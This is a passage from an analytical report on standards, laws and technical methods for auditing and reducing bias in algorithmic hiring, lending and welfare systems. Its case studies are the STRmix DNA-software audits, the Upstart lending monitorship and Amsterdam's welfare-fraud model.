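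Other documents deal with bias itself. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, but as a technical report it sets no requirements for companies. It has also been a European document since 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers how to treat unwanted bias in software that sorts people into categories or predicts a number. IEEE 7003, from an engineers' association, sets out a process for identifying the groups a system may affect, recording decisions about bias in a "bias profile", and monitoring the system after launch.

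The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two voluntary guides. NIST SP 1270 warns against treating bias as a purely statistical problem, because it can also come from institutions and from the people who build and use a system. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework organises a company's work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence and impartiality requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. This should make those certificates more reliable, but it doesn't qualify anyone to test hiring software. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists a 2026 European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but their work is rather different from recalculating selection rates.

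| Document | What it covers | Who checks | Limit on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's policies, risk assessments and reviews | A certification body, if the company wants a certificate | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify companies under 42001 | Accreditation bodies, such as Britain's UKAS | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources and measures of bias, for information | Nobody | None |
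| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of bias throughout a system's life | The company, or an assessor it hires | None |
| IEEE 7003 | A process for identifying, recording and monitoring bias | The company, or an assessor it hires | The company sets its own |
| NIST SP 1270 | Guidance on kinds of bias | Nobody | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing AI risks, including bias | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | The company sets its own |

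An employer buying software should therefore ask which document a developer's certificate refers to. Even a well-known certificate may not satisfy the law. In a webinar on the EU AI Act, Britain's national standards body, BSI (2026), compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act's quality management rules and found that the standard doesn't match those rules as written.

### How audits of DNA software met a standard and left gaps

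Even a standard for testing can be too vague to guarantee a useful test. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, published in April 2026, examined a standard for software that American crime laboratories use to analyse mixtures of DNA. An analyst enters data from a crime-scene sample and a suspect's profile, along with an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

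LR = P(DNA evidence | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA evidence | the suspect did not)

A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Prosecutors can present this figure at trial. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it.

Each laboratory must test such software before using it in real cases. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board issued the standard for these tests, ASB 018, in 2020. The researchers treated the tests as audits and studied five public reports on STRmix, which ran to more than 280 pages. Two were from New York City, and the others were from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The researchers listed every requirement in the standard, read each one as permissively as they could, and found that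 all five audits could pass. They then compared the audits with the standard's stated aims and found gaps at every stage.

The audits were supposed to cover the software together with its user. But Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case would have to estimate. In one of New York's audits, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. In the same audit, New York asserted that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but didn't test this. Some reports also suggest that the software's developer had carried out part or all of the audit.

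ASB 018 defines validation as checking performance against "predetermined specifications", but the laboratories' reports often stated none. The laboratories described results as "high" or "close", or as what they had expected. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected. Without a limit set beforehand, it is unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

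The amount of testing also varied widely. For one experiment, New York tested 40 five-person mixtures and Maryland tested 17, and neither explained why its number was enough. If each mixture counted as one test and produced no errors, 40 tests would rule out an error rate above about 7% with 95% confidence, while 17 would rule out only a rate above about 16%. All five audits measured accuracy only on single-person samples, which are among the easiest, although the standard also allowed simple two-person mixtures.

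The most serious gap was in how the laboratories handled bad results. New York's report on an earlier version described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The laboratories did not use the errors found in any of the five audits to rule out particular types of sample, even though setting such limits was a main purpose of the audits. The reports also left out details of the samples and results that an outsider would need to check the conclusions.

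The researchers traced these gaps to the standard's wording. Laboratories had to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, which required very little of them. Accuracy and user input were also separate requirements, so a laboratory could measure accuracy with perfect inputs, show elsewhere that a wrong input changed the result, and never measure how often analysts' mistakes led to wrong answers. It had to test samples representative of its casework, but didn't have to write down what range of samples it planned to analyse.

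In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. In two other federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside limits that the laboratories had set. Without those written limits, the judges could not have protected the defendants in this way.

The study has important limitations. Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the audits were older than the standard. The findings therefore show what the standard permits, though a strict assessor might accept less. The researchers expected about 100 such reports to exist, so the five public ones may be unrepresentative. Two of the researchers also often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it unusually well but also have an established view of it.

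Bias auditors should test hiring software together with the recruiters who use it, since people often follow biased recommendations. The company should state before the test what result would be unacceptable. The audit standard should name who does each part of the work, so that a developer can't quietly audit itself on the employer's behalf. A bad result should limit where the tool may be used, so if it works poorly for finance jobs, the audit should rule out using it for them.

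Other parts of the DNA case don't apply to bias audits. A laboratory can test DNA software on samples it mixed from known people, but nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done well. A false positive is plainly an error, whereas a gap in selection rates may be justified. A criminal defendant also has a lawyer who can challenge the audit before a judge, while a rejected applicant usually has neither a lawyer nor a hearing, so a vague standard for bias audits would probably receive much less scrutiny.

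### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act makes bias testing a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for bias likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce that bias. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for. For example, a developer that trained a tool on applicants in Spain would have to consider whether it suits applicants in Finland.

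Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The developer must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so the developer largely chooses them.

In most cases, the developer also decides whether it has met these requirements. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, points out that most high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit don't need an external audit before use. A developer may even conclude that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception should rarely help developers of hiring tools that score or rank applicants, because the Act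 doesn't allow it for systems that profile people.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a hiring tool generally isn't covered, although its applicants have as much to lose as many borrowers.

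The deployer has to write an impact assessment that describes how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. It does not have to calculate an impact ratio. It sends the assessment to the authority that supervises the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

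### The delay to the EU's rules

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on unfinished technical standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that late standards and late national arrangements for supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, adds that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish.

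The delay may continue to have an effect after the Act's duties begin. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally become subject to the duties only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a final deadline. A developer could therefore have a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards. It is unclear how regulators will treat software that a developer retrains every few months.

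Existing European discrimination law applies in the meantime. Napolitano describes an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group, into how Facebook distributed job advertisements that didn't target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The Dutch human rights institute found Facebook's system discriminatory in February 2025, and France's equality regulator did so in October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It argued that its software finds the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

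### Europe's draft standard on bias

A developer can comply with the AI Act without using any standard. But if a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the developer has met the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it.

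So far, the Commission has cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that the citation took effect on 14 October 2026. The risk management standard is still a draft, and the public in Germany could comment on it until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The bias standard, prEN 18283, is also a draft and opened for public comment in October.

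According to Napolitano's summary, the draft requires a developer to identify the groups at risk, starting with the traits listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the developer must choose a metric, justify the choice and set its tolerance for error before testing. The developer records all this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation. A system can't optimise every fairness metric at once, according to the draft, and the developer has the burden of showing that the system is acceptable.

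These requirements would prevent some of the failures in the DNA audits. Setting a tolerance before testing makes it harder to call any result "expected" afterwards, and a written justification gives a regulator specific reasons to challenge.

The draft is weaker on what happens after launch. It requires a developer to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Global Witness discovered the gap in Facebook's job advertisements by looking at who saw them. A developer that tested only the output might also miss a gap that appears because recruiters read only the first page of results.

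Applicants wouldn't see the bias profile either; only the developer and the authorities would. Napolitano notes that applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness objective the developer chose or what level of bias it considers acceptable. Most people will therefore still depend on a campaign group or a lawsuit to reveal a problem.

The draft's scope, as summarized in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is troubling because a company might not regard a profitable bias as unwanted. But the same sentence places this in the context of the AI Act, and no standard can make unlawful discrimination legal. The final version should still make clear that a company's own specification can't excuse bias that the law forbids.

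### Who writes the standards

*Standardised bias?* observes that Article 10 of the AI Act sets out principles but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. In Europe these are CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, includes representatives of organisations from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU.

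The argument for this arrangement is that legislators lack the expertise to write test procedures and can't easily update them. The objection is that bias standards involve choices about fairness, and the people who can spend years on a committee are likely to come disproportionately from companies with something to gain. Parliament left the details to the committee, whose draft bias standard would pass many of those choices on to developers by letting each one choose its own metric and tolerance.

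In October 2025 the committee's parent bodies approved emergency measures to speed up the AI standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reported that these allowed small groups of already active experts to finish drafts, and allowed publication without a final vote if national members had supported the draft at the public comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the comment stage remained open to everyone. But it also said that when the final vote is skipped, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that a union or disability group had already pointed out.

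This didn't happen with the quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that experts reviewed all the comments and sent the draft to a final vote. It also describes the unions' contributions to the risk standard and to an early draft of the bias standard. The European consumer group ANEC helped write the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. So companies are not the only participants, although taking part doesn't mean equal influence.

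The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, received a complaint about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. In November 2026, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to address transparency at the organisations developing the standards.

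The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission's own proposal would cut the average time for setting standards from six years to four, make it easier for smaller firms to take part, and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" in place of unfinished standards. The Commission adopts these specifications itself, so they could make a public authority directly responsible for the choices about fairness.

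*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends involving people other than a standard's intended users. Laboratories prefer flexible rules that fit what they already do, while defence lawyers have reasons to look for loopholes. For hiring tools, lawyers who represent rejected applicants could look for them too, and would probably ask at once how a committee intends to treat applicants whose race or sex is unrecorded.

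### California and Illinois

California doesn't require employers to test hiring tools for bias, but it gives them a strong reason to. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems, including cases of disparate impact. If someone brings a claim, the court or agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were, and how the employer responded.

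An employer that ignores a bad result therefore gains little from having tested and may have created evidence against itself, but employers can't assume that ignorance will protect them if they never test. The rules don't specify a metric or make a good result a complete defence, so employers can't know in advance how much testing is enough.

The rules also address two problems from the Workday case. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years, which should leave applicants with more evidence. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent, so it is harder for a developer to argue that it only supplied the software.

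PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are considering more transparency and testing requirements for employers and developers. It links the pressure for stricter rules to a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers through one hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended every racial group at the same rate. No single employer could have discovered the full scale of this disparity from its own records, which is a good reason to require developers to test as well.

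Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal if the AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law also bars them from using postcodes as a proxy for protected traits, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. It does not require audits or set a minimum impact ratio.

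An older Illinois law is closer to a testing rule. If an employer relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview, it must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't advance, and of those it hires. A state agency then analyses the data for racial bias, so the company doesn't choose its own auditor. But an employer can avoid this requirement by having a recruiter help decide, much as New York employers can avoid an audit by giving a score less weight.

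### The federal retreat from disparate impact

State law matters more because the federal government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact standard. In an April 2025 order, President Trump argued that the standard presumes discrimination from unequal results, even where an employer has no discriminatory policy or intent. In the administration's view, this pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, which undermines selection by merit and equal treatment of individuals.

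Agencies acted on the order. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, leaving the workers who filed them to sue on their own. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The White House also recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, though companies can still use the framework to look for bias.

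Critics reply that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute. They also dispute that the standard requires racial balancing, since an employer can justify an unequal result and Title VII expressly doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The standard is particularly important for software because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. If applicants had to prove intent, many biased tools would be almost impossible to challenge.

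The administration's concern has some basis. As *Ricci* showed, an employer that discards valid results because it is worried about a racial gap may itself be discriminating. But that risk is a better argument for accepting well-supported business reasons than for abandoning the inquiry, because some changes don't disadvantage anyone on a protected ground. For example, an employer that drops an irrelevant penalty for career breaks treats nobody worse because of sex.

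The administration also opposes state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden developers, and that laws such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 also cited the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed.

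Differing state rules do burden developers, especially small ones. The argument about false results is less convincing, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. The health-care algorithm, for example, predicted costs well, but correcting its bias made it better at identifying who needed care.

Title VII is also a legal obstacle for the task force, because it preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that it forbids. The federal government could argue that California's and Illinois's rules push employers into racial preferences. The states can reply that their rules only require employers to avoid unjustified effects. Courts may therefore hear the dispute over disparate impact as a dispute over state power.

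### Fixed thresholds or judgement in each case

None of these standards and laws sets a minimum impact ratio that every hiring tool must reach. Similarly, the draft European standard on risk management requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to BSI.

A fixed threshold would let employers compare products, let regulators check compliance cheaply, and prevent developers from lowering their standards to suit their results. Without one, careful developers can look worse than careless ones. Suppose one developer requires an impact ratio of at least 0.9 and its tool scores 0.88, while another accepts anything above 0.7 and its tool scores 0.72. Only the second tool passes its developer's test, even though the first is fairer.

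But relying on a single number would often lead to the wrong conclusion. A harmless tool can fall below 0.8 by chance in a small group or for a reason related to the job, and a biased one can stay above it. Some employers would also adjust their decisions by race or sex just to reach the number, which the Justice Department objects to.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* suggests a way to combine precise rules with judgement. ASB 018 needed to require each laboratory to state an acceptable error rate, in terms clear enough that the software could fail to meet it, but the rate didn't have to be the same for every laboratory. The draft bias standard follows this approach, but it would be much stronger if developers had to publish their tolerances, since buyers could then see that one developer had chosen 0.9 and the other 0.7.

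A regulator could also set a threshold that triggers further investigation. The four-fifths rule originally worked this way, because an employer with a low ratio could still defend the practice. Such a rule would need an exception for very small groups and a way to investigate serious complaints about tools above the threshold. It would leave room for judgement, but a developer with a ratio of 0.72 would have to explain it to someone outside the company.

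## Reducing bias in a system

A developer that finds an unjustified disparity can change the training data, the training procedure, or the way it turns scores into decisions. All three approaches assume that the software predicts the right thing. The health-care algorithm predicted cost when it should have predicted illness, so better cost predictions would not have helped. The developer also has to know, or infer, which group each person in the data belongs to.

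### Changing the training data

Reweighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. The usual weight for a person in group g with outcome y is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the outcome's share, and P(g, y) is the share of records with both. Suppose an employer has records on 500 men, 300 of whom got good performance ratings, and 500 women, 200 of whom did. A man with a good rating then counts as 0.83 of a record and a woman with a good rating as 1.25. For poor ratings, the weights are reversed. In the weighted data, half of each sex has a good rating, so sex no longer predicts the rating, and neither does any input that was useful only as a proxy for sex.

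A model trained on reweighted data doesn't need applicants' sex as an input. But if the original difference between the groups was real, the weights distort it and make the model's predictions less accurate. Reweighting also doesn't change individual ratings, so if managers marked down good workers who had taken career breaks, the model may still learn to reject people like them.

Developers can instead repair the data by altering it. Upstart, an American lending platform, uses the average income of a college's graduates to help predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes how the company adjusted this figure for minority-serving colleges, which it defines as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Upstart rescaled the incomes so that these colleges match the others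 on average. If a minority-serving college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall. This removes the average gap, whether it came from discrimination in the job market or from something that affects repayment.

According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 compared several algorithms meant to make predictions fairer. Its author concluded that the algorithms don't always work as promised, and that how much predictive power they lose depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

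### Adding fairness to the training objective

Training normally searches for the model parameters, θ, that give the smallest average error. A developer can add a penalty for treating groups differently:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ × |S₁(θ) − S₂(θ)|

The first term is the average error over n people, where ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for each person is from the recorded outcome. S₁ and S₂ are the two groups' average scores, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap between them. When λ is zero, the model trains as usual. The developer can instead minimise the error subject to a firm limit, |S₁ − S₂| ≤ ε, or replace the average scores with another measure, such as the false negative rate.

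In a related method called adversarial debiasing, the developer uses a second model to detect disparities in the first model's output, and trains the first model so that the second detects none.

These methods let the developer control the trade-off directly by training the model at several values of λ and comparing the results. The choice of λ is a policy decision, so the developer should record who made it. An employer that buys finished software usually can't use these methods.

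Decisions can be very unequal even when two groups have the same average score. If every woman scores 50, while half the men score 20 and half score 80, both averages are 50, but a cut-off of 70 would select half the men and no women. A gap in average scores that was closed during training may also reopen when the model scores new applicants, especially if one group was small in the training data and the model learned patterns peculiar to those few examples.

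### Adjusting scores and cut-offs

An employer can adjust a hiring system's cut-offs without retraining the model. If 50% of men but only 40% of women score at least 70, the employer could lower the women's cut-off until 50% of women pass too. It would need to know each applicant's sex when making the decision. If the same score predicts the same performance for both sexes, the employer will reject some men whom it expects to do better than some of the women it accepts. If the scores understate women's ability, a separate cut-off could make the decisions more accurate. A separate cut-off doesn't change how women are ranked against each other, so if that ranking is poor, the employer may still accept less able women ahead of more able ones.

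US law largely rules this method out in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Relman Colfax explains that using a protected trait in a credit model is generally disparate treatment. EU law leaves more room for positive action, but the Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) that equally qualified women can't get automatic and unconditional priority.

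An employer can still change the cut-off for all applicants, and it can consider fairness before it uses a tool. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding test results because of race but said employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. Choosing the fairer of two models before either has scored an applicant looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, though it is unclear whether courts will always agree.

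### Equality by making people worse off

All these methods can close a gap by harming the group that was doing better. Suppose software detects 90% of tumours in one group of patients and 80% in another. A developer could equalise the rates by making the software miss more tumours in the first group. Some patients would die and nobody would benefit. Philosophers raise this problem as the levelling-down objection to equality. The method that Pleiss and colleagues examined, which replaces some of a system's predictions with random ones, makes predictions worse for the group that had the better ones.

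The objection is weaker when places are scarce. If an employer will interview exactly 20 people, rejecting a man frees a place for someone else, so no opportunity is lost. One can also value equality for its own sake, for example because worse treatment marks a group as inferior. But I doubt many patients in the second group would want the software to miss more of other people's tumours.

A developer can avoid levelling down by minimising error for whichever group has the highest error rate, instead of penalising the gap between groups. Making the better-served group worse off then gains nothing. The developer should also publish each group's error rates before and after the change, because the gap alone doesn't show which groups gained.

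### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of a disparate-impact case is to decide whether the company refused an available, less discriminatory alternative. Software often has many possible alternatives because two models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, and so select different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative therefore exists in nearly all cases, and that companies should have to make reasonable efforts to find one. Rejected applicants would struggle to find one themselves because they have neither the model nor the data.

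A basic search works like this:

1. Measure the current model's accuracy and disparity.
2. Train many alternatives, for instance by drawing different samples from the training data, dropping inputs or changing the training settings.
3. Discard those that are not accurate enough.
4. Choose the one with the smallest disparity on data that played no part in training.
5. Measure the chosen model again on a further set of data.

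The final step guards against luck, because the best-scoring of 100 models probably looks better than it is. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ran such a search on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. They retrained a model on up to 100 random samples and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. As they tried more models, the average disparity on new data shrank, with no loss of usefulness to the company. But they also became less likely to pick the model that turned out to be the least discriminatory of the set.

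#### What theory allows

A company might reply that it can't equalise selection rates without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measured a model's usefulness, U, as the share of qualified people it selects minus c times the share of unqualified people it selects, where c reflects the cost of a bad choice. A model with equal selection rates and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

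U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, c × n₂/n₋] × (B₁ − B₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of groups 1 and 2 who are qualified, and B₁ is larger. The groups have n₁ and n₂ members, and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 are qualified in group 1 and 400 in group 2, and c is 1. A perfect model would select 500 people from group 1 and 400 from group 2. The way to equalise these numbers that reduces U least is to add 100 of the 1,100 unqualified people, all from group 2, which lowers U from 1 to 0.91. A real model that selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified ones has a U of only 0.6, far below the 0.91 that is possible with equal numbers. The company therefore can't claim that it is mathematically impossible to improve both accuracy and equality. However, the proof only applies if someone already knows who is qualified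 and can make some decisions at random, so it doesn't show that a developer could build the better model.

A company could also argue in its defence that searching for a better alternative would take too long. Laufer and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But they also proved that, with full information about the population, a company can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. A law that required an alternative to be noticeably, not just slightly, better would therefore remove most of this defence.

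#### Judging an alternative in court

New data create a harder problem, because by the time of a lawsuit the applicant's experts may know whom the model selected, which the developer couldn't have known. They could propose a rule that selects everyone who succeeded in the old data and everyone in the new data. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new, but no employer could use it. Less obvious versions of the trick are hard to rule out, because a complex model can memorise the data it will be tested on in court.

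Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider the proposed model's complexity as well as its results. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging a company's past conduct by the data it had before launch, and using all the data to decide what it should do next. They leave open how a court should reconcile the two. That division seems fair to me, because a developer that couldn't tell two models apart did nothing wrong by picking the worse one, but would be wrong to keep using it once the difference is clear.

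### The Upstart dispute

The law firm Relman Colfax tested these ideas on a commercial model as Upstart's independent monitor. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could discriminate, and they and the company agreed to appoint the firm. It found that Black applicants' impact ratio for loan approval was below 0.9, its threshold for seeking alternatives.

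Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an earlier report in the series, describes the search. The monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the training settings, retrained the model each time and measured the results. It would not recommend a model that created a significant disparity for another protected group or predicted risk much less accurately for one. Two of the models were of particular interest:

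| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' impact ratio | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.9 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, but the monitor found that it overestimated defaults, so the true losses could be smaller.

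The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how much extra error was acceptable. When the monitor tested Upstart's model on five subsets of the data, the average error had a standard error of ten points. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty by using the model, so an alternative whose average error was within ten points of the model's would probably serve the business equally well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Upstart preferred to test both models on the same subsets and measure the difference between them. It argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably inaccurate, and that its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy.

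Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference, because both models face the same borrowers. But with enough data it can detect a loss too small to matter. The monitor's method can miss a loss that does matter, because its margin depends on how much testing someone has done, not on how large a loss a lender can tolerate. With the 15 subsets that Upstart used, the margin would have shrunk from ten points to about five. The parties would have done better to agree on a tolerable loss before the search. Some lenders already do this, using the same tolerance they use to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. Upstart usually replaced a model only for an improvement of at least one point, which suggests that smaller differences mattered little to its business.

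The monitor also tested whether a difference in error between two models would last. It trained both on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the less discriminatory model did better on two of the five subsets. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may disappear in use. But the team had used later loans to decide which inputs to drop, which may have helped the less discriminatory model, and both models were simpler than Upstart's own.

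Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so it never adopted Model 2. By the final report in March 2024, the company had accepted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including searching for an alternative whenever an impact ratio falls below 0.9. It planned to use its newer method, adversarial debiasing, only below 0.8, because of the cost. Upstart and the monitor never agreed on when the company must adopt an alternative. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model exactly on the chosen measure, even an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing", because developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on that measure. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

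The federal law behind the dispute has since changed. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit opportunity, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using the standard in its supervision. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to continue this kind of testing because disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. For an ordinary personal loan, however, the duty to look for an alternative now depends mostly on state law.

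### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that a bias correction can work in testing but fail in use. The city wanted software to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers made by hand. An investigation can delay payments and lead to demands for bank statements or a visit to the applicant's home. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, sex or age.

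The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones in one set of results. But of the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. Reducing the first gap widened the second, as these figures had made likely.

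To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Records of non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation counted for less, and those of non-Western applicants whose cases had not counted for more. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The model then passed the city's test, but the bias changed direction when the city used it on live applications in the summer of 2023:

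| Process | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, on past applications | Men and non-Dutch nationals; people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as Western ones |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Little difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Reweighted model, on live applications | Women, by 22%, and Dutch nationals |

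The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing cases worth investigating. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations. The reason the bias reversed is less clear, but chance may have played a part, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half of them came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants overall, a 22% difference between the sexes would give a z of about 1.7, just short of statistical significance.

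Correcting one disparity also affected others. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might not protect migrant women.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

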